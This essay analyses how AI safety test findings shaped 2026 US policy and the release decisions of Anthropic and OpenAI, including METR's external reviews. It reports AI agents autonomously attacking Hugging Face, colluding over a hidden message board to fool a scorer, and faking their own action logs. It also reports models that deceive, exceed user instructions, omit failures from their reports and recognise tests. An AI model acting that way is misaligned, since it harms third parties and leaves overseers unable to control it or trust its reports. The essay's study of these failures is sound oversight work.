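The order that Trump planned to sign on May 21 was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which directed government agencies to improve their own defenses. The draft also set up a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access to the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, would lead the classified tests used to decide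 whether a model qualified. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters he had postponed the order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order, Semafor reported, while OpenAI supported it. Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign.

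Trump signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days of access instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Treasury also runs a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

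The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Suppose Anthropic had given the government Mythos Preview on February 24, when its own staff first got it, and the government had used all the time allowed. Partners could have started work on March 26 under the signed order, but not until May 25 under the draft. In fact, many partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. A long review would have delayed the people fixing the flaws as well as Anthropic's sales, so the lobbyists who wanted a shorter period had a respectable argument, whatever their motives.

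### Did the findings cause the order?

Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and both its timing and its contents suggest that Mythos prompted it. The order is almost entirely about cybersecurity, whereas a general change of heart about AI safety might have led to rules on biological weapons or deceptive models. It also gives a leading role to the Treasury, whose secretary had reacted first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the order's roots to Mythos in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

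The administration had also reversed its position on AI safety. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". On returning to office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to submit their safety test results. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Hill (2026) in April that "a bunch of people" in the administration were realising that AI progress had not plateaued, although some officials had predicted the previous summer that it would. Ball had left the government by then, but he knew the people involved, and his account fits what they did next.

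The main evidence on the other side comes from Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, which cites two sources on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. One of them said work on the plan had begun before Mythos was released. If so, the administration was already moving towards testing, and Mythos at most sped it up. But the timing rests on one anonymous source, and the plan concerned models that governments use, while the June order covers developers' most capable models whether or not a government buys them.

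A second reason for doubt is that much of the order was not new. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CSIS therefore thought the order might not change how developers deal with the government in practice. It also concluded that worries about Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach.

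If Anthropic had never tested Mythos for these abilities, or had kept quiet about the results, the White House would probably have received much the same warning from OpenAI within a month or two. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, after consulting the administration. This suggests that Anthropic's findings mainly made officials alarmed sooner. But officials might have taken less interest in OpenAI's warning if Anthropic had not already shown them why it mattered.

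Lobbying explains the final text better than any test result does. Nobody reported a finding between May 21 and June 2 that made Mythos look less dangerous, yet the maximum review period fell by two-thirds. The findings very probably explain why Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in the spring of 2026, but they explain much less of its content. In Weiss's terms, their conceptual use was large and their instrumental use modest. Some use may also have been symbolic, since CSIS describes the order as an acknowledgment that the administration had to do something, "no matter how timid".

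The decisive exchanges were also spoken, and nobody has published a record of them. Vance heard about the model in a briefing and passed on his concern by phone, and another phone call helped stop the May order. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials heard about the limits of the tests, such as the lack of defenders in the simulated networks, or only about the flaws in every major operating system.

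On June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him privately that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Rudd was describing an authorised red-team exercise on the government's own networks, and Warner cited it to argue for faster testing of new models before release. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, people on social media repeated the line without mentioning the exercise, as if the NSA had suffered a real breach.

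### Doubts about the danger

Some people in Washington doubted the warning. One administration official told Axios that the government should evaluate every leading model, but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Sacks said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat", but that he did not think it was one as long as everyone used such tools to strengthen their security. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, later blamed Anthropic's troubles with the government on "ridiculous fear mongering" by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

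There were also commercial reasons for suspicion. Vance had suggested in Paris that AI companies ask for regulation to crush future competitors, and Anthropic had asked for federal rules more than most. A warning that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising for it, and Anthropic had already set the price partners would pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

AISI's evaluation is the best check on Anthropic's claims, because the institute ran its own tests and does not sell Claude. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought it backed up those claims. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, read the same evaluation and thought the matter was still unsettled, since AISI could not show that the model threatened well-defended systems. They were answering different questions. AISI's results support the claim that Mythos was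 exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but leave open how much damage it could do to an organisation that was watching for an attack.

Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's warning was largely true, though the company may well have profited from it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model, tested by AISI in May, completed the simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. That increase could easily be luck. But the new version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code. The partners could have contradicted that figure if it were wrong.

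### What became of restricted access

On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing after several weeks of talks with the government, which had earlier asked it to wait. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* explains that Fable 5 was a limited version of a new model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic continued to restrict. Two months after the April announcement, the public could use a relative, with safeguards, of the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell widely.

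The public release lasted only days. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company considered the jailbreak narrow and believed it gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models on sale.

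A reported weakness, which again reached the White House privately, appears to have led to a model's withdrawal within days of its release. But the jailbreak may have been an occasion to act on an earlier grievance rather than the real cause. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation that had access to Mythos and, according to the White House, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic had never learned how to talk to it.

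The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Trump's order had disclaimed any compulsory licensing, but ten days after he signed it, officials used export law to impose controls that were at least as drastic.

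Anthropic improvised restricted access in April in response to one model's test results, and eventually made it permanent as its normal way to release dangerous cyber abilities. On October 6, it opened a three-tier program in which security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work. They can use Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block ordinary customers. The original Glasswing partners moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

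### The cryptography findings

The developers used the same private channel when their models began to make progress against encryption. Anthropic published part of this work in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

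Other findings stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6 in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private conversations had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

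The New York Times had reported the request a few days earlier. It said the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

It is unclear whether they all complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The NSA then disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts may be compatible, because an agency can ask for a pause in one line of research without thinking of this as slowing AI.

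There is better evidence that the findings affected the NSA's own conduct. In early December, the agency publicly urged organisations to move faster to encryption that can resist new attacks. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. According to Faisal, the Financial Times attributed it to the companies' unpublished results, not to the papers Anthropic had just released. As with the banks in April, officials responded quickly by warning others to protect themselves.

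This time, though, the public had no system card to read and no AISI evaluation to compare with the companies' claims. Secrecy is easier to justify for a method of breaking encryption than for most AI findings, but it prevents outsiders from judging the danger or the response. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, the government's testers had gained far more influence over releases by December than CSIS expected from the voluntary order in June.

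## OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models

OpenAI presents its decisions on the Astra models as its own, although the NSA may have privately rejected some AI models in 2026. Between July and November, the company paused training, delayed one Astra model, cancelled the next and released a third. It attributes these steps partly to test results and partly to a real attack that its AI agents carried out on another company.

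### From the Hugging Face attack to GPT-6 Astra

Fortune (2026) recounts that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face on their own. They were supposed to be working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR later investigated the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped runs in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while engineers secured the research systems and extended monitoring.

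Astra, a different model, was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's staff were testing it in early August, and the company reached a conclusion about the results within days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that evaluations "over the past few days" had revealed a large advance in coding and hacking. Based on these evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement whether testers had written the Capabilities Report that its framework calls for, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or who made the final determination.

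Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold.

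On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model until then, and found two unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

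This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the relevant part of the threshold concerns "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system. The company evidently judged that a model able to defeat those two could defeat many others, which is a reasonable and cautious inference.

In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. On September 3, 27 days after the first warning, it published Astra's system card under the name GPT-6 Astra. The finding did not stop the release, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long it delayed the model without knowing the original release date. But the finding did change the product, as OpenAI initially gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to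 trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the attack explains and what the tests explain

OpenAI's later statements make it possible to separate the effects of the attack from those of the Critical finding, at least roughly.

The two-week training pause was mainly a response to the attack. OpenAI has not published the dates of the pause, but on August 18 it described the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than August 4. The tests that caused alarm about Astra took place in the few days before August 7, so OpenAI probably stopped training before it had most of those results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also dates the pause from the attack, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a model's escape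 from its test environment.

Most of the new monitoring seems to have had the same cause. OpenAI now requires it for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Sol is rated only High in cybersecurity, so the Critical finding on Astra cannot explain a rule that covers Sol. The finding extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

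| Decision | Main prompt | Rule that applied | Cost OpenAI stated | Would test results alone have led to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping risky runs in research clusters, July | The attack | None that OpenAI cited | Delays to research | No |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The attack | None that OpenAI cited | Two weeks of training | Probably not |
| Holding back the largest planned training run until August 28 | Both | Safeguards during development, for a Critical model | A delay of unstated length | Possibly |
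| Pausing Astra work that lacked stricter security, August 7 | Critical finding | Same | Some work still paused on August 18 | Yes |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Alignment tests | An internal standard with no published pass mark | None | Yes, if the standard had existed without the attack |

The largest run is the hardest to classify. It was for future versions of Astra, so the framework would have required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before training them. But the framework did not specify how well to isolate a training run from the internet, and the attack had just given engineers a vivid reason to set a high standard. OpenAI restarted the run after putting its new requirements in place.

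OpenAI wrote that the measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likened the 20 percent overhead for monitoring to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. This overstates the overhead, because OpenAI does not monitor everything its clusters do. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

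OpenAI could have taken some of these precautions before July. It had monitored its coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to the test involved. Someone assigned to check which runs had no protection could have found this gap without any finding about a new danger.

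Members of Congress also reacted to the attack before they heard about the tests' Critical finding. In July they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models. In *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reproduced by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argues for passing the bill that year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. A capability score alone could not support that argument, because it is only evidence of what a model could do.

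The attack led OpenAI to improve its tests. It placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of doing its work. Without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement put Sol's rate at 48 percent, presumably from a different version of the test. Either result would have been a strong warning if OpenAI had run such a test in June.

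### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release over concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day.

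*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports two reasons given by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what the user had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behavior. The persistence and the unauthorised behavior may well have the same source, because a model that keeps trying to get past an obstacle is more useful if the obstacle is a bug but more dangerous if somebody put it there on purpose.

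Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have published figures for either fault. The figures must exist, because Jackson reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also had earlier results to compare them with, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether a model obeys restrictions, respects warnings, and deceives users about its coding or about a broken search tool. The public got a spokesperson's summary of GPT-6.1 Astra but no system card.

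The rule behind the decision is also only partly public. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in early September by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), describes a mandatory alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. Jain's remark that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a similar standard for release. The Preparedness Framework may have applied too. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, but OpenAI interprets the Critical level as requiring protection against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its authority would have weakened the case that unauthorised actions were under control.

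Even with these gaps, this case is better evidence than the earlier ones of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI had a planned release date, its researchers found a specific fault, and the company abandoned the plan. In April 2025, by contrast, it overrode testers who felt that a GPT-4o update was off but had no score to support that impression. OpenAI promised that year to let such impressions block a launch, but the GPT-6.1 Astra decision did not test that promise because the model failed on measurements.

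No source without a stake in the matter has confirmed this. Government pressure could also explain the decision, but nothing published connects the NSA with it. The attack in July is a more plausible influence. After weeks of headlines about its agents, OpenAI would have found it very awkward to release a model that it knew was more deceptive and less obedient than the last one. It might still have launched a model with the same scores in June, before the attack.

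### Was the cancellation cheap?

Critics have a good argument that OpenAI gave up little. According to Jackson, the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept the result of the initial training and discarded only the later training. GPT-6 Astra was then less than four weeks old and still OpenAI's best public model. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended release date in October.

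A shortage of computing power may have made waiting even easier. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September, demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its current model loses fewer sales by postponing the next one. Nobody has shown that this affected the decision, though, and a more efficient model could have eased the shortage.

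The timing was convenient for OpenAI in some ways. The news came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when a reputation for restraint would be useful. OpenAI also published its proposal on safety documentation for training the same day. But DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, was the next day, and Jackson thought that losing a model then would hurt. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and there were signs that investors disliked the talk of unsafe models. The Journal also published the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is only weak evidence against a staged announcement because companies sometimes arrange leaks.

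The finding may still have influenced OpenAI's decision, even though the cancellation required little sacrifice. OpenAI could respond to a bad result with another round of training and a new version number. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about what the company would do if the fault lay in the base model, or if a competitor had just overtaken it and the repair would take a year.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same two faults

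OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers the two faults that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's summary, in which OpenAI reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those in which a model works through tasks as an agent. The risk of a model exceeding the user's instructions arises mostly in such work, so this is moderately good news about unauthorised action. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have reversed most of the decline.

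OpenAI did not completely fix the deception problem. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The card's "Blocker Deception" section appears to cover this problem. An agent with this fault might report that it had finished a job without mentioning that one step had failed. This is less alarming than lying to hide an attack, but it is a form of the fault for which OpenAI had cancelled the previous model, and this time OpenAI released the model anyway.

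OpenAI may have had good reason. The rate could be far lower than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or the omissions could be less serious. OpenAI also applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, which can make up for some bad behavior by the model. Without published results for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check how much changed between September and November.

OpenAI seems to have compared both models with the last one it had released. It kept GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse, inside the company and began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about equal on most tests. This standard is easy to apply and prevents large declines between releases, but small ones can add up. If OpenAI tolerated a 10 percent rise in some fault with every release, the fault would be about 60 percent more common after five releases.

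GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful benchmark. OpenAI had called the model its most aligned, partly because it never attacked the tempting targets in the test inspired by Hugging Face. But zero failures in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and a model may behave differently in other settings. On September 9, OpenAI amended the model's system card to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

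On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The attacks Jackson describes include using fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but this did not reassure Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, because the model was uncertain about this and also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

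Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", and argued that similar scores on a more capable model mean OpenAI is falling behind, because such a model is harder to control. That argument is persuasive for a model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in its ability to speed up AI research. The scores may also be weaker evidence than before, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was harder to monitor in some of them.

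### Who should make the decision

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A competitor might also see OpenAI's delay as an opportunity and release something worse.

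The release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates this argument better than the cancellation does. A company doesn't need a regulator's permission to withhold its own product, and OpenAI's staff found the faults in the cancelled model before any outsider could have bought it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found the model Critical, chose the safeguards, tested them and declared them sufficient, all in less than four weeks. An outside body with the power to block the release would have mattered there, though it would have had to work fast and have much better access than most evaluators get.

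Companies also reach different conclusions from similar worries. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14, four days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Sam Altman explained OpenAI's choice by writing that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Both companies may have been right about their own models, but there was no common standard for judging this.

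OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. Lehane wrote that AI developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and asked Congress for mandatory requirements and independent verification. Altman also told staff in September that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause. OpenAI has a competitive interest in shared rules too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis published on December 1, reports the company's view that pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The analysis also notes that the proposal, which would make developers prove their safeguards at successive thresholds, does not specify where the first threshold lies or how to pass it.

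OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, the day after the date on the GPT-6.2 card. Developers contain a model during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and add protection against misuse before public release. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. By this account, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was an ordinary result of the process.

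But the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during research, so no decision about a public release could have prevented the attack. OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That doesn't include the time taken to notice a problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of learning of concerning activity, and for the most serious alerts it gave staff up to 30 minutes more to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work.

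## What METR's reviews changed at AI companies

OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and its executives decided what to do about them. An outside evaluator could check both steps, but only with the company's help. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, also studies models and practices inside those companies that the public never sees. It has no legal right to this access. The company grants it, chooses which confidential evidence to share, and can usually redact METR's report before publication. A company that resents a report may refuse METR access in the future.

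In 2026, METR's reviews influenced what companies disclosed and where they looked for problems. There appears to be no public case of a company stopping a release or a training run because of a METR review.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also disclosed how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly its models were improving. METR assessed whole companies rather than a particular launch, which makes sense because an AI system can cause trouble inside a company months before customers get it.

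METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

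METR had previously had to submit some evaluations to companies for approval, but no company had the right to approve this report. A company could still withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its confidential information. All four companies stayed, though readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

METR conceded that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced both the pilot's terms and the report's text. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons makes the report less useful to regulators, who will want to know which of the four companies has the weakest controls. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study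 the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may be true, but METR also warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

None of the four companies appears to have publicly credited the report with a change in its safeguards. METR also gave each company a private report, which may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Two months after METR's warning, OpenAI was still not fully monitoring some test runs, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during them. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but they organised without permission and continued for days.

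### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how its agents had behaved. They published the results on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agreement set seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

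Under the agreement, the team did not examine several of the questions a board or regulator would most want answered: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site. For this visit, OpenAI gave them a selection from what became a set of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had built the data set, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second draft, they noted that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again on August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had simply searched for any agent that had visited the main message board, an unsanctioned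 channel through which the agents communicated. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

METR put the weakness of its evidence in writing, OpenAI provided better evidence, and METR significantly revised its report. This is good evidence that an evaluator's wording can change what a company does, although in this case it changed the investigation and not a model or a safeguard.

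METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The test also contributed, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. It doesn't excuse the agents that joined the attack, because they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

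To read every transcript in six days, three people would have had to read about 70 each per day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the total length at around 10,000 novels. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One reviewing agent failed to make clear that an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

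METR also could not run the research model responsible for about 95 percent of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. According to The Decoder, METR had argued after the incident that a thorough inquiry requires the ability to run every model involved and search its training data, so this first review was narrow by METR's own standard.

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI still allowed METR to publish only thirty of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning quoted in its private version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR's statement assures readers that it has mentioned every important omission that it knows of, but they still have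 to trust its judgment of what is important.

METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It admitted that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of its choices, though it stood by its substantive claims. The admission matters because a busy executive or minister may remember a report's emphasis better than its details.

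OpenAI had described many of its new safeguards by August 18, eight days before METR published its report, so it is hard to credit the report for them, though METR's private drafts may have helped. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI has extended that monitoring to more of its work.

### Agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument

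Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports that rating by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm that misaligned models might attempt.

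METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

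Some invented numbers show why their reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to cause one, and safeguards that fail. Someone who trusts Anthropic's training and safeguards might put these chances at 1, 50 and 10 percent. Someone who relies mainly on the model's limits might put them at 10, 1 and 50 percent. Both arrive at one chance in 2,000:

> 0.01 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

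If the next model certainly has the ability, the first person's estimate doubles to 0.1 percent, while the second person's rises a hundredfold to 5 percent. An evaluator who agrees because current models lack an ability may have to withdraw that agreement after the next training run.

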